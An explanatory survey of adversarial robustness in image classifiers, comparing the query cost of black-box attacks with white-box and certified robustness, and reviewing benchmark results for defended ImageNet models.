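# Black-box query cost compared with white-box and certified robustness of the same model

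## What are query cost, white-box robustness and certified robustness?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such inputs, and researchers measure it in three main ways. Query cost is the number of inputs an outsider must submit before one of them fools the model. White-box robustness is how well the model withstands attacks that use full knowledge of its internals. Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no small change to a given input can alter the model's answer. All three depend on how the model behaves near its inputs, which is a reason to expect them to agree.

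The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel value in the photograph by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record and too small for a person to see. GoogLeNet, a network trained on the large photo collection ImageNet, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the images.

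Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the model's error with respect to every pixel, which gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. They then changed each pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever increased the error. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, these changes together shift the output by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

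### Boundary, margin and budget

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. The inputs at which the top two scores tie form its decision boundary. The margin $\rho(x)$ of an input $x$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point that the model classifies differently:

$$\rho(x) = \min \{\, \|x' - x\| \;:\; \text{the model gives } x' \text{ and } x \text{ different labels} \,\}$$

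Some authors use "margin" for the gap between two class scores, which is a different quantity. The distance depends on the norm. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ distance is the straight-line distance.

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change a test allows the attacker to make. An attack can succeed on a correctly classified image only if the margin is no larger than the budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that sets $\varepsilon$ at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$ for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and at 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ for ImageNet. These conventional budgets are small enough that the true label should not change.

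Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. A model that makes many errors without an attack will have low robust accuracy even if the attack adds few more. For that reason, *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) instead reports the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs whose predicted label the attack changes.

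### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker holds the complete model, weights included, and can compute gradients. With score-based access the attacker submits an input and gets back the score of every class. With decision-based access only the winning label comes back. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, regard this last setting as the most practical one, and it is also the hardest. (There are transfer attacks too, in which the attacker prepares the images on a substitute model; these may need no queries at all, so they say little about query cost.)

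Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard white-box attack. It repeats the step from the panda example in small moves, and whenever the image exceeds the budget, it moves the image back to the nearest allowed point. Square Attack, a score-based method from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), recolours a randomly placed square, queries the model, and keeps the change if the correct class's lead has shrunk. HopSkipJump is decision-based. It starts from an image that the model already labels differently and moves it towards the original. At each stage it queries random points around the boundary, uses their labels to infer which way the boundary faces, takes a step, and finds the boundary again by binary search.

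In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of one scale, indexed by the number of queries. An attacker with unlimited queries would learn the classifying function exactly, and so would effectively have white-box knowledge. On that view, query cost is the number of queries needed to get from black-box to white-box access.

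In practice, "white-box robustness" often means a score under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) because published defences were repeatedly broken by attacks better tuned than those their inventors had tried. AutoAttack runs two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, then a white-box attack that searches for the smallest successful change, and finally Square Attack with 5,000 queries. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which is a query attack, a study that correlates AutoAttack scores with Square Attack results is partly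 comparing a measure with itself.

The models that do well under AutoAttack mostly owe it to adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to classify them correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the method as a min–max problem. For model weights $\theta$, training pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a loss $L$ that measures error, it amounts to

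$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed change to each image, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training to reduce the loss on those altered images. An early version of this adversarial training by Goodfellow and colleagues cut one network's error on attacked handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered images.

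### Upper bounds and lower bounds

A certificate is a proof, for one particular input, that the model's prediction stays the same everywhere within some distance $R(x)$, the certified radius. Some certificates come from bounding what the network can compute. Others come from randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Whatever the method, the three distances stand in a fixed order:

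$$R(x) \;\le\; \rho(x) \;\le\; \|x_{\text{adv}} - x\|$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is any adversarial example that any attack has found. The right-hand inequality holds because the margin is the distance to the nearest differently classified point, and the attack has merely found one such point. The left-hand one holds because a certified radius that reached past the boundary would be a false proof. (Randomized smoothing estimates its votes by sampling, so there the statement holds with a stated high probability, and it concerns the smoothed classifier.)

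Every attack result is therefore an upper bound on robustness, and every certificate is a lower bound. Likewise, across a whole test set, certified accuracy is at most true robust accuracy, which is at most accuracy under attack (Maleki and Adibi, 2026, *Cascading Robustness Verification*). True robust accuracy usually can't be computed exactly. Croce and colleagues point out that doing so is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and exact solvers do not scale to large models.

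A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. Suppose an attacker draws $N$ random points within the budget, and each has a probability $\beta$ of landing where the model errs. All of them miss with probability $(1-\beta)^N$. With $\beta$ at one in a million and 10,000 queries, that is about 99%, even though adversarial examples exist. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) formalizes this argument in a proposition that, for some unsafe models, an attack of this kind returns "safe" with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Real attacks search far more efficiently, but their failure still doesn't prove that no adversarial examples exist.

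In practice, the interval can be narrow on the attack side. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compared a pool of strong attacks with an exact solver on networks small enough for the solver to handle. On average, the attacks overstated the distance to the boundary by 4.09% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and by 2.21% on CIFAR-10. Certificates tend to be looser. Most verifiers replace the set of outputs that the network can reach with a larger, simpler set that is easier to analyse. If the larger set crosses the boundary, they cannot certify the input, even when the true set does not cross. In an MNIST example from Maleki and Adibi, a relatively tight verifier certified 22% of images, and combining it with one that needs less computation raised the figure to 36%, against an upper bound of 48%. The network was the same throughout, so the 14-point gain came from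 the choice of verifier.

Any comparison of query cost with white-box robustness relies on two upper bounds on $\rho$. Query attacks and white-box attacks each find a distance equal to $\rho$ plus some slack, and the slack differs between them. Because both distances include $\rho$, there is reason to expect them to agree. But a difference between two models may come from the slack, which can be most of the measured distance for query attacks.

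### Three readings of query cost

The inequality orders distances, so it does not apply to query counts. To compare query counts with distances, a researcher must fix some quantities and measure the rest, and studies differ in which ones they fix.

The most literal way to measure query cost is to fix the perturbation budget and count queries until the attack succeeds. Andriushchenko and colleagues did this for three ordinary ImageNet classifiers, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Square Attack needed 197 queries on average against Inception v3, 73 against ResNet-50 and 31 against VGG-16. These averages cover only successful attacks, so a model can look easy to fool because its hardest images are left out. In the same experiments, VGG-16 was more robust than ResNet-50 by failure rate but less robust by mean queries against Bandits, an older score-based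 attack, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5. Bandits failed on 10.2% of images against VGG-16 and 6.8% against ResNet-50, while its successful attacks took 511 queries on average against VGG-16 and 939 against ResNet-50.

Another way to measure query cost is to fix both the perturbation budget and the number of queries, then report how often the attack succeeds. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) allowed up to 20,000 queries per image at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and recorded the remaining accuracy. This measure accounts for images on which the attack fails, but not for how quickly it succeeds on the others. Dong and colleagues give the example of an attack that breaks one defence completely in 100 steps and another in 10. Final accuracy is zero for both, yet most people would call the first defence more resistant. They therefore recommend plotting accuracy against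 the number of queries, and against the perturbation budget, instead of reporting a single figure. The ranking of two models can also change with the budget. Under white-box attack, a model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, beat one trained with PGD at a budget of 0.05 but lost to it at 0.15.

The remaining option fixes the number of queries and measures how small a perturbation the attacker can reach. It suits attacks like HopSkipJump, which start from an image that already fools the model and keep shrinking the change. *ROBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) uses it to measure half-distortion, the perturbation size at which an attack halves a model's original accuracy, after 5,000 decision-based queries. Dividing by the original accuracy keeps a classifier from looking fragile merely because it was already often wrong. This is the only one of the three measures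 that gives a distance, so only it can go directly into the inequality above. The distance a query attack finds can be much larger than the one a white-box attack finds. For a standard ResNet-50, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the half-distortion was 2.77 for the query attack and 0.10 for the white-box attack.

Accuracy at a fixed budget and the median smallest perturbation can also rank models differently. Dong and colleagues ran NES, an attack that estimates gradients from the scores of random samples, against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. At the fixed budget, the ordinary network kept 0.0% accuracy and the JPEG defence 2.1%, which makes the defence slightly more robust by that measure. But the median smallest perturbation was 0.004 for the ordinary network and only 0.001 for the defence, which makes the defence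 much less robust.

In theoretical work, Głuch and Urbanke define query complexity differently, as the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can cause at least half the error that the best possible white-box attacker could cause. Because this threshold is relative to the white-box result, a learning method that produces fragile models and one that produces sturdy models could have the same query complexity. A finding about query complexity in this sense therefore does not carry over to the raw query counts in the benchmarks.

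### Two levels of correlation

The claim that query cost and white-box robustness "correlate" can also mean two things. It can mean that classifiers that resist one test tend to resist the other. To check this, the half-distortion benchmark measures 16 ImageNet classifiers both ways, and Djilani and colleagues do the same with defended models at a budget of 4/255. Or it can mean that, for a single model, images further from the decision boundary take more effort to attack. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* found a strong linear correlation of this second kind, across images, between the distances that its attacks reached and the exact distances.

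Query counts can correlate with robustness across the inputs to one model without correlating across models, and the reverse is also possible. For example, in every model, images far from the decision boundary might take more queries to attack than images close to it, while the model with the widest margins might have a boundary so simple that an attacker finds it quickly. Choosing between two models requires the correlation across models, while predicting which images a given model is likely to get wrong under attack requires the correlation across inputs.

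Pearson correlation and rank correlation are both in common use. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 to 1 (a perfect rising one). Rank correlation replaces each value with its place in the order and measures how closely the two orders match. The choice matters most when one model is far from the rest, as adversarially trained models often are. Among the 16 classifiers of Maho and colleagues, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a white-box half-distortion of 2.56, while the other 15 lie between 0.08 and 0.31. A single point like that can determine the Pearson correlation almost by itself, but it has much less influence on the rank correlation, which ignores how far it is from the others.

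## Why should a model with wider margins cost more queries to fool?

An attacker who sees only a model's scores has to work out which changes to an image bring it closer to the decision boundary, and each query reveals a little of this. A rough estimate of the direction is enough when the boundary is near, but the attacker needs an accurate one when the boundary is almost as far away as the perturbation budget allows, because nearly all of the change then has to point the right way. For a linear classifier, this argument implies that the query count grows with the square of the margin. Under an opposing theory, the query count depends on how hard the boundary is to guess and hardly at all on how far away it is.

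### The linear case

A linear classifier with two classes computes the score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ from the $d$ values of an image and chooses the class by the sign of the score. The gradient of the score is the weight vector $w$ at every input. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the margin is $\rho = |f(x)| / \|w\|$. A white-box attacker knows $w$, moves the image straight towards the boundary, and succeeds whenever the budget $\varepsilon$ is at least $\rho$.

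A score-based attacker can measure $w$ one direction at a time. The attacker queries $x$ and $x + u$, where $u$ has length 1, and the difference between the two scores is exactly $w \cdot u$. On a curved classifier, the step has to be short and the result is approximate. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) uses such measurements to bring the earlier score-based attacks into a single framework.

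Suppose the attacker measures $n$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$, all at right angles to one another. The natural estimate of $w$ is the part of it that lies within those directions:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot u_i)\, u_i$$

Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, proved that no other estimate from the same measurements is sure to point closer to the true gradient. A full set of $d$ perpendicular directions would recover all of $w$. Because the directions are random, each accounts on average for the same share of the squared length, $1/d$, and $n$ of them account for

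$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{w}\|^2}{\|w\|^2} = \frac{n}{d}$$

The attacker now spends the whole budget on one step along $\hat{w}$. That step changes the score by $\varepsilon \|\hat{w}\|$, or about $\varepsilon \|w\| \sqrt{n/d}$, and the score has to change by $\rho \|w\|$ to reach the boundary. The attack therefore succeeds when

$$n \;\ge\; d \left( \frac{\rho}{\varepsilon} \right)^2$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so $d = 3072$, and the usual $\ell_2$ budget is 0.5. An image with a margin of 0.1 takes about 123 queries and one with a margin of 0.25 takes 768, plus one query in each case for the original image. At 0.5 the attacker needs all 3,072 directions, and beyond 0.5 no number of queries is enough, because even a step along the true gradient doesn't reach the boundary within the budget. These are typical values, because the share of $w$ captured depends on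 which directions are drawn. With 123 directions that share varies by about an eighth of its mean, and with 768 by less than a twentieth.

The three ways of measuring query cost all follow from this formula. For a fixed perturbation budget, the number of queries grows as $\rho^2$. For a fixed number of queries $N$, the smallest perturbation that fools the model is about $\rho\sqrt{d/N}$, which is the margin times a factor that depends only on image size and $N$. Two linear models tested on the same images therefore rank the same way under query attack and white-box attack.

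When the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ and the number of queries $N$ are both fixed, the attack fools exactly those images with margins below $\varepsilon\sqrt{N/d}$, so the query limit acts like a smaller budget. A limit of 10,000 queries does not hinder the attacker on CIFAR-10, but on Inception v3, whose input images have 268,203 values, it cuts the effective budget to 19% of the nominal one. A white-box attack at the same nominal budget would therefore fool some of the images on which the capped attack fails.

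Label-only attacks do worse than the formula predicts, because a label carries less information than a score. For 5,000 queries on an image of about 150,000 values, the factor $\sqrt{d/N}$ is about 5.5, but the two half-distortions that Maho and colleagues measured for the standard ResNet-50 differ by a factor of about 28.

### Why real attacks take fewer queries

Measuring the full gradient of Inception v3 for one image would take 268,204 queries. In the $\ell_2$ tests by Ilyas and colleagues, NES, an attack that estimates gradients from random samples, averaged 2,938 queries on the images it fooled. Under the linear formula, that many queries would be enough when the margin is about a tenth of the perturbation budget.

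A crude estimate of the gradient is often enough to fool a model. Ilyas and colleagues gave an attacker the correct sign of the gradient for a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest. The attacker then took one step at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, and the model misclassified more than 60% of the images.

NES also loses some accuracy by averaging its measurements instead of combining them optimally. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, derived that for directions drawn uniformly, such an average captures $n/(d+n-1)$ of the squared length, while the optimal estimate captures $n/d$. In the CIFAR-10 example, averaging raises the number of queries from 123 to 128 at a margin of 0.1, and from 768 to 1,024 at a margin of 0.25.

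An attacker can also do better than the formula predicts, because random directions are optimal only for someone who knows nothing about the gradient in advance, and attackers usually know something. Ilyas and colleagues found that the gradients at successive steps of an attack typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good first guess at the next one. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so an attacker can measure a block of pixels at once. Their Bandits attack uses both patterns. In the $\ell_2$ tests, it failed on 15.5% of images, against 34.4% for NES, and used 999 queries on average where NES used 2,938 on the same images.

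These savings complicate comparisons between models. Bandits saves more queries on a model whose gradients are smoother across neighbouring pixels, so when two models differ in this smoothness, their margins alone don't explain the difference in query counts.

### Boundaries that are nearly flat

The factor $\sqrt{d/n}$ still applies to neural networks, although they are not linear, if their boundaries are flat enough. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied how far an image is from the boundary when it can move only within $n$ randomly chosen directions. The case $n = 1$ is random noise, and $n = d$ gives the ordinary margin $\rho$. For linear classifiers, they proved that the distance is $\rho\sqrt{d/n}$, up to constants that approach 1 as $n$ grows. A CIFAR-10 image moved in a single random direction must therefore travel about 55 times the margin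 to reach the boundary, which explains why classifiers that fail under attack can withstand much random noise.

For curved boundaries, the theorem comes with a condition. Fawzi and colleagues take the boundary between two classes and, at each of its points, fit the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it. The curvature $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest such ball, so a flat boundary has $\kappa = 0$. The boundary has to be smooth, and for every class whose boundary is near enough to matter, the curvature must satisfy

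$$\kappa \rho \;\le\; \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2} \cdot \frac{n}{d}$$

where $\rho$ is the distance to that class's boundary and $\zeta_2$ is a constant slightly above 1 for large $n$. The distance within the random directions then lies, with high probability, between $0.875\sqrt{\zeta_1}$ and $1.45\sqrt{\zeta_2}$ times $\rho\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\zeta_1$ is a similar constant slightly below 1.

The form of the condition comes from geometry. An attacker confined to $n$ directions has to travel about $\rho\sqrt{d/n}$, mostly parallel to the boundary. Over a distance $s$ parallel to it, a boundary of curvature $\kappa$ bends by about $\kappa s^2/2$, which here is $\kappa\rho^2 d/(2n)$. This bend is small compared with the margin $\rho$ only if $\kappa\rho$ is small compared with $n/d$, so the boundary has to be flatter when the attacker measures fewer directions.

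The requirement is strict. For a 95% guarantee on CIFAR-10, the smallest ball must have a radius of at least 25 margins with 768 directions, and about 230 margins with 123 directions. Even when this condition holds, the theorem only places the distance between 1.6 and 3.2 margins with 768 directions, where a linear classifier would give 2. The theorem can therefore rank two models only if their margins differ by more than a factor of about two.

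Real networks followed the rule much more closely than that. Fawzi and colleagues tested two small networks, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger ones on ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. They divided the measured distance by $\rho\sqrt{d/n}$, so perfect agreement would give 1. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 for all four networks, with $n$ ranging from all the directions down to a hundredth of them. With a hundredth of the directions, the ratio varied between images by 6% to 8% on ImageNet and by 34% on MNIST, where a hundredth is only about eight directions.

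That is good evidence for the geometry, but only indirect evidence about query attacks. Fawzi and colleagues used a white-box method to find the nearest boundary point within the random directions. On a linear classifier, $n$ queries are enough to locate that point, but on a curved one the gradient changes along the way and the attacker has to measure it again. Fawzi and colleagues also did not estimate $\kappa$ for the networks, which is hard in so many dimensions. They relied on plots of two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked nearly flat except where three classes meet. The networks also date from before adversarial training became common, and a defence that widens margins may also change the curvature.

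### Averages that leave out the failures

Even when wider margins require more queries, an average over only the successful attacks may not show it. Take two linear models with the same $d = 3072$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, each tested on three images. The first has margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which take 122.9, 491.5 and 1,105.9 queries by the formula, with a mean of about 573. The second has margins of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7. Its first image takes 123 queries, and the attack fails on the other two because their margins exceed $\varepsilon$, so the mean over successes is 123. By this average the second model looks almost five times easier to fool, although the attack succeeds on only one of its images and on all three of the first model's.

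Leaving out the failures can also hide an improvement in the model. Suppose that a model's margins are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and that the attack succeeds on every image, taking 1,024 queries on average. If a defence multiplies every margin by ten, the attack succeeds on only a tenth of the images. The margins of those images are still spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so the average is still 1,024.

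The same distortion appears in published comparisons. In the $\ell_\infty$ tests of Ilyas and colleagues, NES averaged 1,735 queries and failed on 22.2% of images, while a simpler version of Bandits averaged 1,781 and failed on 11.6%. On the images that NES fooled, Bandits averaged only 1,214 queries, fewer than NES despite its higher overall average. If Bandits succeeded on all of those, the additional images it fooled took an average of about 5,900 queries each, which raised its overall average. This compares two attacks on one model, but two models under one attack can differ in the same way.

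Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, warn that the average over successes "gives a false sense" when the success rate is low. They also report an average over all images and a curve of the success rate against the number of queries. Another remedy is to count each failure as a success at the query limit. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2020) do this, with a limit of 10,000, in a supplementary analysis in *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. In the example with three images, this raises the second model's average to about 6,700 and leaves the first at 573, which puts the two models in the right order. The figure of 6,700 means little by itself, because a higher limit would raise it.

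### Query cost as unpredictability

The formula gives the number of queries an attacker with no information about the model needs to fool it on one image. But a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so an attacker who has measured it once can use it on every other image. Attacking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images separately, each with a margin of 0.1, would take about 123,000 queries. An attacker who first uses 3,073 queries to recover $w$ and $b$ exactly needs no more after that. This total doesn't depend on the margins, so it would be the same if every margin were 0.25.

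Głuch and Urbanke count queries in this shared way. In their model, the attacker puts a limited number of yes-or-no questions to the classifier, then loses access to it and has to supply a perturbation for every possible input. Stated in full, their query complexity for a learning algorithm trained on a random sample $S$ of $m$ points is the smallest $q$ for which some attacker with $q$ queries satisfies

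$$\Pr_{S}\Big[\,\text{error caused by the attacker} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \text{error caused by the best white-box attack}\,\Big] \;\ge\; 0.99$$

The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm. The attacker does not know which sample the model was trained on or any random choices made in training, and so is uncertain only about which of the possible boundaries training produced.

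This leads to a lower bound. Fix a perturbation rule before asking any questions, and let $P$ be the chance that it does at least half as well as the best white-box attack on whatever model the training produces. Let $P^*$ be the highest such chance that any rule can have. If the attacker may fail with probability $\kappa'$, then

$$\text{query complexity} \;\ge\; \log_2 \frac{1-\kappa'}{P^*}$$

Głuch and Urbanke prove this through the entropy of the possible outcomes, but it is also a matter of counting. After $q$ yes-or-no answers there are at most $2^q$ different records of answers, so the attacker can choose among at most $2^q$ rules. Each works on at most a share $P^*$ of the possible models, and together they must cover a share of $1-\kappa'$. If the best fixed rule works on one model in a million, for example, an attacker who may fail 1% of the time needs at least 20 queries. (*Bits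 Leaked per Query* (2025) derives a related bound for language models, in which the number of queries is inversely proportional to the information in each reply.)

A small $P^*$ means that the possible boundaries differ so much that no single attack works on many of them. Głuch and Urbanke describe this as high entropy. A high-entropy boundary can still run very close to the data. Their clearest example is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. The data lie on two parallel line segments of length $m$, one for each class, a distance $z$ apart, with about $2m$ training points scattered over them at random. Where one segment has a long gap between training points, the other class's region bulges into the gap. The bulge comes within the budget of $z/10$ only if the gap is longer than about $1.8z$.

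An attacker who knew where the gaps were could push nearby inputs into them. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to search the whole length, because the gaps fall at random and finding one doesn't help locate the next. Głuch and Urbanke prove that this takes at least on the order of $m$ queries if $z$ is not too small. Their proof is for an attacker who wants nearly all of the best white-box error, while the definition requires only half. Lengthening the segments while keeping the same spacing between training points raises the number of queries in proportion. The share of inputs close to a bulge stays about the same, so the typical margins don't change.

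Other learning algorithms give very different results on the same data. If the algorithm fits a straight line between the segments, the attacker can find two points on the line by binary search and work out the whole boundary, however large the sample. A support vector machine picks the line with the widest margin, which is almost exactly halfway between the segments. Every margin is then about $z/2$, so no attack within $z/10$ succeeds. The query complexity is zero because the attacker only has to reach half the achievable error, which is also zero. The support vector machine therefore has the lowest query complexity of the three models, and the nearest-neighbour model, with its scattered weak spots, has the highest.

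The other main result concerns quadratic neural networks, which have one hidden layer that squares its inputs. The networks must tell apart points on two concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network's boundary is an ellipsoid, and its errors lie where the ellipsoid cuts through one of the spheres. Głuch and Urbanke argue that an attack needs at least on the order of $d$ queries, but they prove this only for a simpler model, in which all the errors lie in a single cap that covers 1% of one sphere and faces a random direction. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. An ellipsoid has about $d^2$ parameters, so they expect that some attack could succeed with on the order of $d^2$ queries.

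In the simplified model, half of the inputs on the affected sphere lie within $2.4/\sqrt{d}$ of the cap, which is about 0.1 when $d = 500$. An attacker who knows the cap's direction can therefore fool the model on these inputs with very small perturbations. But in high dimensions two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, and a perturbation rule designed for one cap works poorly on a cap at right angles to it. The share of caps that suit any one rule therefore shrinks exponentially with $d$, and its logarithm is of order $d$. The bound cannot be improved much here, because an attacker can find the cap's direction with order $d$ queries by querying random points and averaging the misclassified ones.

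The edge of the cap is flat, and the linear formula also requires on the order of $d$ queries to recover a flat boundary. The two theories differ in the factor $(\rho/\varepsilon)^2$, which is the reduction in queries for an attacker who wants to fool the model on a single image and can stop early because the boundary is near.

These lower bounds are weak as practical guarantees. Another theorem relates query complexity to accuracy. If the model's error rate is $\delta$, the best white-box attack raises it to $\eta$, and each point within the attacker's reach has a probability of at most $C\delta$ of being misclassified, then the query complexity is at least $\log_2(\eta / 3C\delta)$. Głuch and Urbanke cite a quadratic network with an estimated error rate of $10^{-20}$, which a white-box attack raises to one half. Even with $C = 1$, the theorem gives a lower bound of only about 64 queries,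 fewer than Square Attack needed on average against an ordinary ResNet-50.

The theory also assumes that the training sample is secret. If the attacker knew the sample and training involved no randomness, the attacker could train an identical model, and the query complexity would be zero. Most models in robustness benchmarks were trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, which anyone can download. The attacker is mainly missing the architecture, the training settings and the random seed, and can make up for much of that by training a substitute model on the same images.

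The linear formula shows how much a substitute is worth. If the cosine similarity between the substitute's gradient and the target's is $c$, then measuring that direction together with $n$ random ones captures on average

$$c^2 + \frac{n}{d-1}\,(1 - c^2)$$

of the squared length, as Cheng, Wu and Zhu show. In the CIFAR-10 example, a similarity of 0.3 cuts the cost of a margin of 0.25 from 768 queries to about 540. Ma and colleagues rely on a substitute even more heavily. Their attack steps along the substitute's gradient, tries the opposite direction if the target's loss falls, and so spends only one or two queries on each step. With a similarity of 0.5, the substitute's gradient alone is enough to cross a margin of 0.25, and a single query confirms it. A model with a margin of 0.1 that resembles no available substitute would still take 123.

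## Across many models, do the two measures rise together?

Two benchmark studies tested sets of ImageNet classifiers with both white-box and query attacks and reached opposite conclusions. Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness could serve as a proxy for black-box robustness, while Maho and colleagues write that "one does not imply the other". Their results are more similar than their conclusions, since both studies found that adversarial training makes a model much harder to fool with either kind of attack. The disagreement is about smaller differences between models trained in similar ways.

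### Nine defended models

Djilani and colleagues ran AutoAttack and 14 black-box attacks on nine models from the RobustBench leaderboard, using 5,000 ImageNet images and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Eight of the models were adversarially trained, and the ninth combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. Ten of the 14 black-box attacks are transfer attacks, which never query the target. BASES and TREMBA start from substitute models and use queries to refine the attack. Only Square Attack and SignFlip rely on queries alone, with a limit of 1,000 per image. SignFlip uses only the predicted label. It starts with a perturbation that already causes a misclassification, shrinks it, and flips the signs of randomly chosen entries to look for a better one.

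For seven of the models, Djilani and colleagues print exact success rates for both of these attacks. The figures are the percentage of predictions that each attack changed:

| Model | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53 | 20.58 | 4.60 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84 | 16.05 | 4.29 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87 | 15.09 | 3.79 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01 | 8.90 | 1.63 |
| Swin-B | 27.14 | 8.71 | 1.28 |
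| Swin-L | 25.98 | 8.65 | 1.65 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95 | 8.56 | 1.42 |

The first three models had standard adversarial training. The other four are larger and newer, and their training also included heavy data augmentation and extensive pretraining.

The Pearson correlation between the AutoAttack and Square columns is 0.99, and the two columns rank the models identically. (Djilani and colleagues plot the relation but give no coefficient; this one is calculated from their figures, as are the other correlations below.)

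AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so some of this agreement could be built in, but the overlap matters little. If AutoAttack fools every image that Square Attack fools, the difference between the two columns is the share of images that only AutoAttack fools. That share still has a correlation of 0.97 with Square Attack's success. SignFlip is not part of AutoAttack, and its correlation with AutoAttack is also 0.99.

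A more serious weakness is that the seven models fall into two groups. The gap between the three older models and the four newer ones accounts for 94% of the variation in AutoAttack success, so the coefficient mostly reflects the newer group being better on both measures. The four newer models provide little evidence on their own. Square Attack's success ranges over only 0.34 percentage points among them, while repeated runs on a single model typically vary by about 0.1 points. The correlation among these four is 0.95 for Square Attack but 0.05 for SignFlip, which was most successful against Swin-L, a model that is level with the strongest under AutoAttack.

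Djilani and colleagues describe this as a plateau, with the latest defences bringing diminishing returns against black-box attacks. Part of the reason is that the four models' AutoAttack scores are also within about two points of each other. AutoAttack scores can therefore distinguish an older defended model from a newer one, but these data don't show that they can identify the better of two top models.

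The benchmark also measures success within a query limit, not the number of queries needed. The closest it comes to a query count is a test of TREMBA, an attack that normally uses about 4,000 queries per image. At that setting, TREMBA fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 89.56% of images and an adversarially trained one on 3.56%. Raising the number of queries to about 16,000 increased the second figure only to 5.24%. So for most images, TREMBA needs more than four times as many queries to fool the adversarially trained model as the ordinary one, if it can fool it at all.

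Djilani and colleagues instead summarize the effect of adversarial training as a fall in Square's success rate from 79.04% to 16.06%. The 16.06% matches the result for the defended ResNet-50 at 4/255, but the 79.04% may come from a different budget, because they also report 79% for Square at 16/255 with twice as many queries. TREMBA's fall from 89.56% to 3.56% is the safer comparison because both figures are at 4/255.

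### When the attacker has a substitute

The ninth model, the mixture, does not fit the pattern. It combines the outputs of an adversarially trained Swin-L and an ordinary ConvNeXtV2-L, and is meant to keep the robustness of the first and the accuracy of the second. AutoAttack changed only 25.48% of its predictions, the lowest figure of the nine models, but BASES changed 4.77%, the highest. The next highest figure for BASES was 2.83%.

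BASES attacks a weighted combination of ordinary models and uses the target's outputs to adjust the weights. Across the eight models other than the mixture, BASES's success has a correlation of 0.91 with AutoAttack's. Including the mixture lowers the correlation to 0.18.

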